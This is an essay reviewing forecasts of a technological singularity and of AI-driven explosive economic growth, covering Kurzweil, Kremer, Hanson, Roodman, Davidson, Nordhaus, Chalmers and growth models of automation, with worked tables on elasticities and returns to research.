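He had a sounder objection to Kurzweil's claim that technology was reaching the "knee" of its exponential curve, where growth suddenly becomes explosive. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no knee, and where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the axes.

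Modis's S-curve forecast of internet use was too low, even though use has a known ceiling of 100% of the population. His fitted curve levelled off at about 72%, but the share in the United States later reached roughly 92%. Fitted S-curves tend to flatten too early and too low.

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that individual technologies level off, but he thinks the final limit is very far away. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That limit leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it gives no reason to think engineers will improve computers at a constant rate, or at all.

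### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for other people to check them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his own count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors, who study the reliability of AI predictions, asked volunteers to mark the 2009 predictions independently. The volunteers judged a little over 40% true or weakly true and about as many false or weakly false. Armstrong organised a similar exercise for the 2019 predictions, in which about a quarter were judged true or weakly true and about two thirds false or weakly false.

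Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a correct prediction. Kurzweil predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses by 2009. A few people did, so whether he was right depends on whether the prediction meant ordinary use. Most of his errors came from expecting people to adopt new technology faster than they did, and some of those predictions came true later. For example, he wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, which was a poor description of 2019 but a fair one of 2025.

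Kurzweil's most ambitious prediction, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, has held up better. In the test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil hasn't yet won his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which requires a much longer test, but many researchers in 1999 thought even the easier version was generations away.

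The hardware forecast behind that date did less well. According to Fourmilab, a website that reviews his books, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a brain by around 2020. He put that capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A $699 graphics card released in 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ in standard arithmetic, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he expected. The simpler arithmetic used for AI narrows the gap but does not close it. AI companies made up the difference by spending vastly more than $1,000, which no one could have predicted from a curve of computing per dollar.

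Kurzweil's economic forecasts matter most for institutions, and they are the weakest part of his record. He expected accelerating technological progress to speed up economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* finds that growth in the United States stayed on its old trend from 2002 to 2024. It exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from COVID-19. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil admits to a "productivity puzzle" and argues that official figures miss much of the value of cheap or free digital products. They probably miss some of it, but unmeasured benefits cannot be used to pay wages or taxes, so they do little to support a forecast about labour markets and states.

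### Why cheaper computing may not raise growth

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) found most of Kurzweil's book unconvincing but took Moore's law seriously. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and Quiggin asked what people would do with the extra computing power.

Computers might do the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would become a tiny part of the economy and further improvements would hardly affect total output. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where Quiggin estimated that technical progress was 4 or 5% a year for decades and 70% a year from about 1990.

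The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is ε and the price is p, the quantity people buy is proportional to p^(−ε), and their total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). The table shows the effects of a thousandfold fall in price.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Money spent on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 251 times as much | A quarter as much |
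| 1.0 | 1,000 times as much | The same |
| 1.2 | 3,981 times as much | Four times as much |

Spending matters because an industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own rate of improvement. Computing that doubles in power every two years improves by 41% a year. If it makes up 5% of the economy, it adds about two percentage points to annual growth. At 1% it would add 0.4 points, and at 50% about 20. Steady growth of around 3% a year therefore requires an elasticity very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

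He suggested one reason the economy might stay on it. Some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement, so even very cheap computing produces only steady gains. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He doubted that the singularity was near but would not rule out a period of extraordinary growth, and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

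Quiggin also noted that computers had barely changed a large part of life. His copy of Kurzweil's book, for example, took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

On 19 October 2026 he reissued the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The elasticity argument concerns what cheap computing does to the economy. It would apply whether superhuman AI arrived in two years or fifty, so it does not support the subtitle's timeline.

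Quiggin (2026) made better use of the argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a second reissue on 29 November, by applying it to tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and sell their models' work. Tokens have become far cheaper and people are buying many more, but total spending will rise only if the elasticity is above 1. He thought AI was more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. Investors would then lose most of the money they had put into data centres. But he said nobody could be sure. Past elasticities come from a period when computing could replace only some kinds of work. If superintelligence could replace nearly all intellectual work, firms might spend on computing much of what they now pay in wages, and past elasticities would be a poor guide to how much they would buy.

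## 1993–2021: Curves fitted to the long history of economic growth

Economic growth did not follow the trends Kurzweil described in computing. Other forecasters fitted their curves to growth itself, using estimates of population or total output that go back ten thousand years or more. Growth has become much faster over that time. It may have accelerated steadily, in two jumps or only once, and each pattern suggests a different future. The evidence that would decide between them comes mostly from before 1500, when few people counted population or output.

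### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave von Foerster's population equation an economic explanation. The explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, as when every farmer copies the design of one plough. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

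Kremer combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, more children survive, and the population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence level. Suppose that output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. For income per head to stay constant, population must then grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Writing c for g/(1 − α) and p₀ for the starting population gives

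dp/dt = c × p²

p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − ct)

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the population becomes infinite after 1/(c × p₀) years, when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Kremer fitted the relation to estimates of world population since one million BC and found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for every extra billion people. For a starting population of 3.02 billion in 1960, the formula gives an infinite population 63 years later, in 2023, compared with 2026 in von Foerster's equation.

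Growth still accelerates if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve still reaches infinity in finite time.

Kremer did not expect the curve to continue. In a fuller version of his model, population lags behind technology, so incomes gradually rise, and richer parents eventually choose to have fewer children. Population growth therefore slows without any shortage of food. But actual population growth had been slowing since the 1960s, so Kremer was explaining a known fact rather than predicting it.

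### Regions separated by the sea

One of Kremer's tests used the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions with more land should have advanced faster, because they started with more people. The table compares each region's population density around 1500 with the density Kremer's equation gives when he sets its growth constant to match the Old World.

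| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Levels of technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculated that four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and five regions one time in 120.

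The equation predicts the correct order of population densities but not their sizes. Its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and it needs a growth constant about six times as large as the one Kremer found in the world population data. He suggested that the population in 10,000 BC may have been larger than the figure in his source, which would reduce both errors.

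The odds of 1 in 24 also hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps its inhabitants. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and that crops spread easily along its east–west axis. His explanation also predicts that the Old World would come first, and with only four or five regions, researchers have little chance of separating the effect of more inventors from the effect of better crops. The test still counts against the idea that technology advanced at the same speed everywhere regardless of conditions.

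### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided the same history into a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and takes over once it is large enough. Hanson used estimates of total world output going back two million years, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long.

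| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the jump matches farming's | 9 days | 246 times |
| Next mode, if the jump matches industry's | 16 days | 144 times |

The last two rows come from dividing 6.3 years by 246 and by 144. If output doubled every 16 days, it would grow almost eight-million-fold in a year. Parliaments often take more than a year to pass one law, so if Hanson's figure were right, it would be easy to argue that existing institutions could not keep up.

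But the figure comes from only two transitions. Hanson obtained a third by counting the evolution of larger brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. That transition also points to a doubling time of about two weeks, but brain size is not economic output, as Hanson acknowledged. Two cases can't show how much such jumps usually vary. They also can't show that another will happen, because the table includes only jumps that occurred.

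The result also depends on how Hanson divided the record. His second model had four modes instead of three, splitting the industrial era in two. It fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but under it the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold.

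The world economy has also never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson's model predicts once industry has fully replaced farming's mode of growth. He put the midpoint of that change at 2020. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. If industry's doubling time is 19 years instead of 6.3, industry grows only 48 times faster than farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is about nine times slower than Hanson's 16 days.

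Hanson trusted his dates less than his growth rates. If industry lasted as many doublings of output as foraging or farming had, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting doublings gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

A third transition would be easier to forecast if a known cause explained the first two. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online course on Bostrom's book, notes that historians have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution, but none stands out as having occurred exactly twice. A good explanation would also have to account for the centuries in which growth did not jump.

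### Bostrom's opening pages

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) begins with this pattern. In early prehistory, he writes, the economy took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. He then gives Hanson's three doubling times and the two-week estimate for a fourth growth mode.

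Where Bostrom discusses extending the growth curve, he writes that "we do not place much weight on this observation", and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously does not need extrapolations from past growth. He offers other reasons later in the book, so critics who say his case rests on the curve would not refute most of his argument even if they disproved Hanson's model.

His disclaimer addresses only part of the criticism, because it covers the history of economic growth, while his 2009 statement about a posthuman future depended on technological trends continuing. Readers may also give the opening more weight than he did. The reading group's summary, for example, concluded from it that economic history makes rapid AI-driven growth more plausible.

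### Roodman's random histories

Smooth curves leave out chance events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. David Roodman added chance to the model in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written when the grant-maker was called Open Philanthropy. His data on world output ran from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

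Roodman used stochastic calculus to build a model in which growth can speed up as output rises, but random shocks constantly push output up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. After fitting the model to the data, he simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output became infinite before 3000 BC, and in others it was still finite in AD 5000.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than nearly certain, but the model's estimated chance of never reaching it, starting from 2019, was only 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median estimated date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. These figures are meaningful only if the model is correct, and Roodman's own checks suggest that it is not.

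He tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next actual figure with the model's range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the industrial economy grew faster than the model predicted from earlier history. All four figures since 1990 have been low compared with the simulations. The smooth curve that ends in 2047 implies growth of about 6% in 2019 and 8% in 2025, but the world economy grew by about 3% in both years.

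The curve has some support in economic theory. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that the model does not explain, and the economy settles into steady growth. In Roodman's version, people can also invest part of their output in technology, as they do in machines and education. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, and its output is the product of the two. Each generation adds an amount equal to one year's output to each stock. Each stock grows from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, while output grows from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Growth gets faster in every generation because technology multiplies the effect of everything else.

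Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman took the infinity in his model as a sign that it leaves out some factor that will matter before then. For example, inventions take time to spread, which would keep growth finite but possibly still very fast. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the economy is unstable in the long run, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of another explosion if the old pattern continues. This claim is more modest than a forecast of an explosion in 2047, and it fits the slow growth since 1990 better.

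### Davidson's case for explosive growth

In 2021, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson asked how seriously people should take the prospect of output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and nearly triples during a four-year presidential term. His Coefficient Giving report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, draws on the long history of accelerating growth but does not depend on it. Davidson argued that if AI made capital a very good substitute for labour, standard growth models would usually predict explosive growth too, because more capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital.

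The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that this result depends on returns to capital not diminishing, and that if they diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows again.

Davidson also argued that even someone who trusts no particular model knows that growth has become much faster over history, and should therefore give some probability to its doing so again. That probability depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Growth of 30% a year would be about ten times today's rate. World population, a fair stand-in for output before 1800, was growing by about 0.25% a year in 1500, so growth has increased roughly tenfold once in the five centuries since. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another tenfold rise in the next century is then 2 in 7, or 29%. If the count starts in 10,000 BC, when growth was about 0.0045% a year, there have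 been nearly three such rises in 120 centuries, and the same rule gives a chance of 4 in 122, or about 3%.

Neither starting date is obviously correct. Many inventions have come since 1500, which favours the shorter period, but choosing a period because growth rose during it makes another rise look more likely than it is. Too little is known to rule out explosive growth or to give it a precise probability.

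### How much of the data is guesswork

Most of these curves use figures from before 1500. Garfinkel examined the sources of those figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had followed a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. A single change from slow to fast growth at that point fitted the data at least as well.

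Kremer had already argued that random errors in the data would tend to hide the relationship between population and growth, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth after it look too fast. This is true on average, but it gives little reassurance when a conclusion depends on one estimate. To show that growth was accelerating before industry, Kremer noted that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Both rates depend on the population estimate for the year 1.

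His main source put the number at 170 million. The appendix to his paper also lists much higher estimates by John Durand and Colin Clark. The table uses all three estimates and starts each from the same 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

| Source | Population in year 1 | Population in 1500 | Growth a year before year 1 | Growth a year, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones, Kremer's main source | 170 million | 425 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
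| Durand (middle of his range) | 300 million | 510 million | 0.043% | 0.035% |
| Clark (for the year 14) | 256 million | 427 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

In Durand's and Clark's figures, population growth slowed after the year 1. Kremer reported that population size still predicted population growth when he used their data, but both series include the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when population and its growth rate rose together. That recent acceleration is enough to produce his result even if nothing similar happened in the previous ten thousand years.

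Garfinkel ran a similar check, assuming that the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power b, so that b = 0 gives exponential growth and b = 1 gives Kremer's hyperbola. Using only data up to 1700, he got a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range is compatible with exponential growth but not with Kremer's equation, though Garfinkel thought the data too unreliable to support either conclusion.

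He also doubted that inventions were the main reason early populations grew. Farmers cleared new land, acquired draught animals and adopted crops from elsewhere. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas helped Old World populations grow, and this growth had little to do with the number of inventors. If he was right, the feedback between population and ideas was weaker than Kremer's model assumes.

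Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that Garfinkel was too generous to the alternative, a model with three separate growth rates. It has more numbers to adjust than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also thought it poorly described the period after 1500, when the data are best and growth clearly kept accelerating. Garfinkel answered that a change spread over several centuries would also look like gradual acceleration. He gave the example of the historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which expanding trade raised wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines.

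The two disagreed less about the future. Garfinkel considered the two stories about equally plausible. Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable, and said that his own forecast from history was "maybe, maybe not". He valued the long record because it undermined the assumption that growth will always stay near its recent rate. Even a sceptic can accept this point, since 3% growth has lasted only a few generations.

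Holden Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (Cold Takes, 2021) that if industry was a fundamentally new mode of growth, one can ask whether a still faster mode is possible. But the answer has to come from studying what AI could do, because a single past change provides no trend to extend.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus searched modern data, which are far better than those for the ancient world, for signs of an approaching growth explosion. He used a model in which growth accelerates even though innovation does not. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25.

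This elasticity measures how readily firms can substitute capital for labour. When it is above 1, firms can use a growing stock of effective capital in place of scarce labour, so the owners of capital receive a growing share of income and output growth accelerates. When it is below 1, scarce labour limits growth however cheap computing gets. Nordhaus called this substitutability the key question. Quiggin's elasticity, by contrast, measured how much more computing people buy when its price falls.

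Nordhaus used the model to derive six signs that should appear as the singularity approaches, and compared them with economic statistics, mostly for the United States.

| Expected sign | What he found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster | Outside computing, prices were falling only slowly |
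| Capital grows faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share was rising, but would take about a century or more to dominate |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of Nordhaus's six tests as rejected. Only the two shares were moving in the expected direction. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity would not arrive before 2100.

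Capital's share of income is the most useful of these measures for studying institutions. If it approached 100%, wages would no longer be the main income of most households. Nordhaus also expected wages to rise faster in the meantime, because each worker would have much more capital to work with. In his model, workers could grow richer even as their share of total income fell almost to zero.

The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2015. They are weaker evidence about 2100, because they can detect only a gradual shift from labour to computers. AI that suddenly became able to do most jobs would leave few traces in earlier statistics. Steam added almost nothing to British growth in the sixty years after Watt's patent, so an economist who applied the productivity test in 1800 would have seen little sign of the growth that followed.

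### The loop that broke around 1960

In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander applied Kremer's explanation to AI. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates and found that, until about 1960, the doubling times were shrinking on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. He attributed the end of that trend to the population slowdown Kremer had described. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Once parents chose smaller families, extra output went instead into comforts and into machines such as tractors, which he pointed out can replace farm workers but can't invent anything.

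Alexander overstated how regular the earlier trend was. He wrote that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern methods would all have projected that the curve would reach infinity at about the same date. But before industrialization, output grew mainly because population did, and the population curve that Yakovenko fitted to the centuries before 1700 reaches infinity only in 3130. Counting the years back from 2020 also helps the points line up, as it did in Kurzweil's countdown chart.

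Alexander then suggested that AI could restore the loop. If money can buy AI systems that do research, more output will again produce more researchers, with no need to wait for children to be born and educated. Growth could then return to its hyperbolic path until something else held it back.

This is a claim about a mechanism, so it could be true even if the curve is wrong. Alexander accepts that the trend ended around 1960, identifies the link he thinks broke, and names a technology that might replace it. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient populations weaken the evidence that the loop drove growth in the past, but they have little bearing on whether AI systems can do research now. Even a perfect hyperbola lasting until 1960 would not have shown that machines could replace inventors.

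Experience since 1960 suggests how the mechanism could fail. The number of researchers kept rising long after population growth slowed, because a larger share of people went to university and into science, but economic growth did not accelerate. Alexander's explanation is that the easier discoveries had already been made. This is consistent with what Bloom and his colleagues found, that each doubling of chip density took many more researchers than before. For AI to restart the acceleration, the supply of AI researchers would have to grow faster than discoveries become harder to make.

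In Kremer's model, growth needed more people because people were the inventors. If AI systems repaired the loop by doing the inventing, the economy could keep accelerating while the human population stayed the same or shrank. That would give states the reason to neglect their citizens that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

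## 2010–2026: From fitted curves to feedback loops and growth models

Alexander's suggestion that AI could make growth accelerate again depends on a loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Good argued for an intelligence explosion but did not specify how strong such a loop had to be. Philosophers and economists have worked on that question since 2010, and by 2026 AI companies had published enough data for a rough check.

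### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers divided Good's argument into three steps in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He argued that people will build AI that matches human intelligence, and that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, then to AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step, decades for the second and years for the third. He added that a disaster, or a decision not to build such systems, could interrupt any of them.

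The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI system 10% better than the best human designer could then design a system 10% better than itself, and so on. After 73 such generations, the newest system would be more than a thousand times as capable as the first.

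Chalmers knew that the gains might shrink from one generation to the next and that capability could then level off, but he thought the gains were more likely to grow. He argued that even among humans, a fairly small difference in ability can have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. But Turing published his theory of computing in 1936, when the basic ideas were still undiscovered. An equally gifted person today joins a field of many thousands and usually makes a much smaller difference.

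### Why research gets harder

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast it could improve after that. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

His examples come from several industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The drug figures partly reflect stricter safety rules, but regulation does not explain why research produced less per dollar in so many fields.

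Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only ten times faster. He also doubts that computing power is a good measure of intelligence. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33-million-fold in fifty years. If someone claims that AI became 33 million times more intelligent over such a period, Thorstad asks what "intelligent" means and whether more of it would give machines power over people.

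The best evidence on diminishing returns is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). Bloom and his colleagues defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity for computer chips had fallen 18-fold since the early 1970s.

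This looks like strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, unless AI systems doing the research could multiply fast enough to make up for it.

### How strong the loop has to be

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how diminishing returns slow research down while self-improvement speeds it up. Which effect is stronger depends on the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. If growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

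Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that making them twice as capable doubles the research they do. The table shows how long progress takes if the first doubling takes one year.

| Return to research | Twice as capable | 4 times | 8 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |

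Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion dies out. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it is hyperbolic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

In Bloom's figures, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so the return to research was roughly 5. Thorstad uses chips as an example of an industry where ideas became much harder to find, yet their return to research was far above the threshold. Progress still did not accelerate, because denser chips could not do the research themselves and the number of researchers grew slowly. For the American economy as a whole, the return was only about 0.32. Neither figure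 can be applied directly to AI, but they show that whether diminishing returns stop a loop depends on how quickly they set in.

### Workers that firms can build

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews about a dozen arguments for and against such growth. It credits Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with showing that AI able to automate research could raise growth, or even lead to a singularity under certain conditions.

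The argument needs only an ordinary production function, such as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. If firms double their machines and buildings but have no more workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and adds another 23%. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going, because labour grows only as fast as the population.

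If firms could buy an AI system that does any job a person can do, labour would grow through investment, as capital does. Doubling both would double output, because 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2. Twice the output would pay for twice the investment, so the economy could keep growing at a constant rate without any new technology.

How fast the economy grows depends mainly on the price of an AI worker. Suppose people save and invest a share s of output, and a system able to replace one worker costs c dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if c is less than 150,000 × s^(10/7). They estimate c from the computing power of the brain, which they take to be 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware of that power costs about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough for 30% growth. If the system cost $150,000 instead, the same formula would give growth of about 6%.

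The calculation also assumes that equipment loses far less than 30% of its value each year. AI chips may last only four or five years, and replacing them would use up roughly half of the extra growth.

Research strengthens the effect. By Bloom's estimate for the American economy, doubling research effort multiplies technology by 2^0.32. If doubling everything else firms can buy, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^β, then doubling both multiplies output by 2^(0.32 + β). Output more than doubles when β is above 0.68, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If firms could buy more of every input, β would be 1. It is lower because nobody can make more land, but land and other fixed inputs would have to account for about a third of production to prevent the acceleration.

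Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against much confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying growth models well beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### When half of all tasks become free

The production function above has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Many tasks are less easy to substitute for one another. For example, an instant diagnosis is of limited use to a patient who has to wait six months for surgery.

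Suppose that the economy consists of two sets of tasks, equally important at the start, which produce amounts a and b. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

At first a and b are both 1, so Y is 1. AI then takes over the first set of tasks and raises a, while b stays the same.

| Productivity of the automated half | Total output | Share of income earned by the other half |
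|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 100% |

Even infinite productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. If all the workers displaced by automation moved to the other half and were equally good at the new work, output in that half would double and total output would reach four times its original level, but it would then stop growing.

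The ceiling depends on the elasticity and on how much work is left for people. At an elasticity of 0.75, output could rise up to eightfold. At 0.9 it could rise up to 512-fold, and at 1 there would be no ceiling. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 but AI took over 99% of tasks, output could rise up to 100-fold. A forecaster who expects AI to do almost all tasks can therefore accept the bottleneck argument and still predict enormous growth.

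The table's last column matters more for institutions. If people do the remaining tasks, nearly all income goes to them as wages, which stay the main income of most households. A bottleneck would therefore protect the labour market as well as limit growth, although workers in the automated half might struggle to change jobs.

Nordhaus called the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour the key question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect it to rise once machines can do every essential task and so replace human workers instead of complementing them. Growth could then approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year.

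The dispute is therefore about whether any important tasks would remain for people. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, says that people will keep paying for some services, such as ballet, because a human provides them. Patel doubts that such services can ever make up a large part of the economy. Nobody has good evidence on this, because customers have never had to choose between a person and a machine that is just as good at everything.

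### Estimates from 0.66% a decade to 30% a year

In May 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital do not explain, by at most 0.66% over ten years. As 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14.4%).

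His method is sound for small changes, but his inputs came from studies of the chatbots and coding assistants of the early 2020s. If AI instead took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

Official forecasters remain closer to Acemoglu than to the AI companies. According to *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth of less than 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs expects just over 2%. Investors and researchers who work on AI often give much higher figures. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) cites 7% from the investment manager ARK Invest and, under certain conditions, more than 20% from the research organisation Epoch AI.

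Ezra Karger and colleagues tested whether experts disagree about AI itself or about its effect on the economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the moderate scenario added only 0.1–0.2 percentage points to expected annual growth. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year, so most groups thought AI could advance very quickly without explosive growth. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, in the fastest scenarios, experts also expected fewer people to work.

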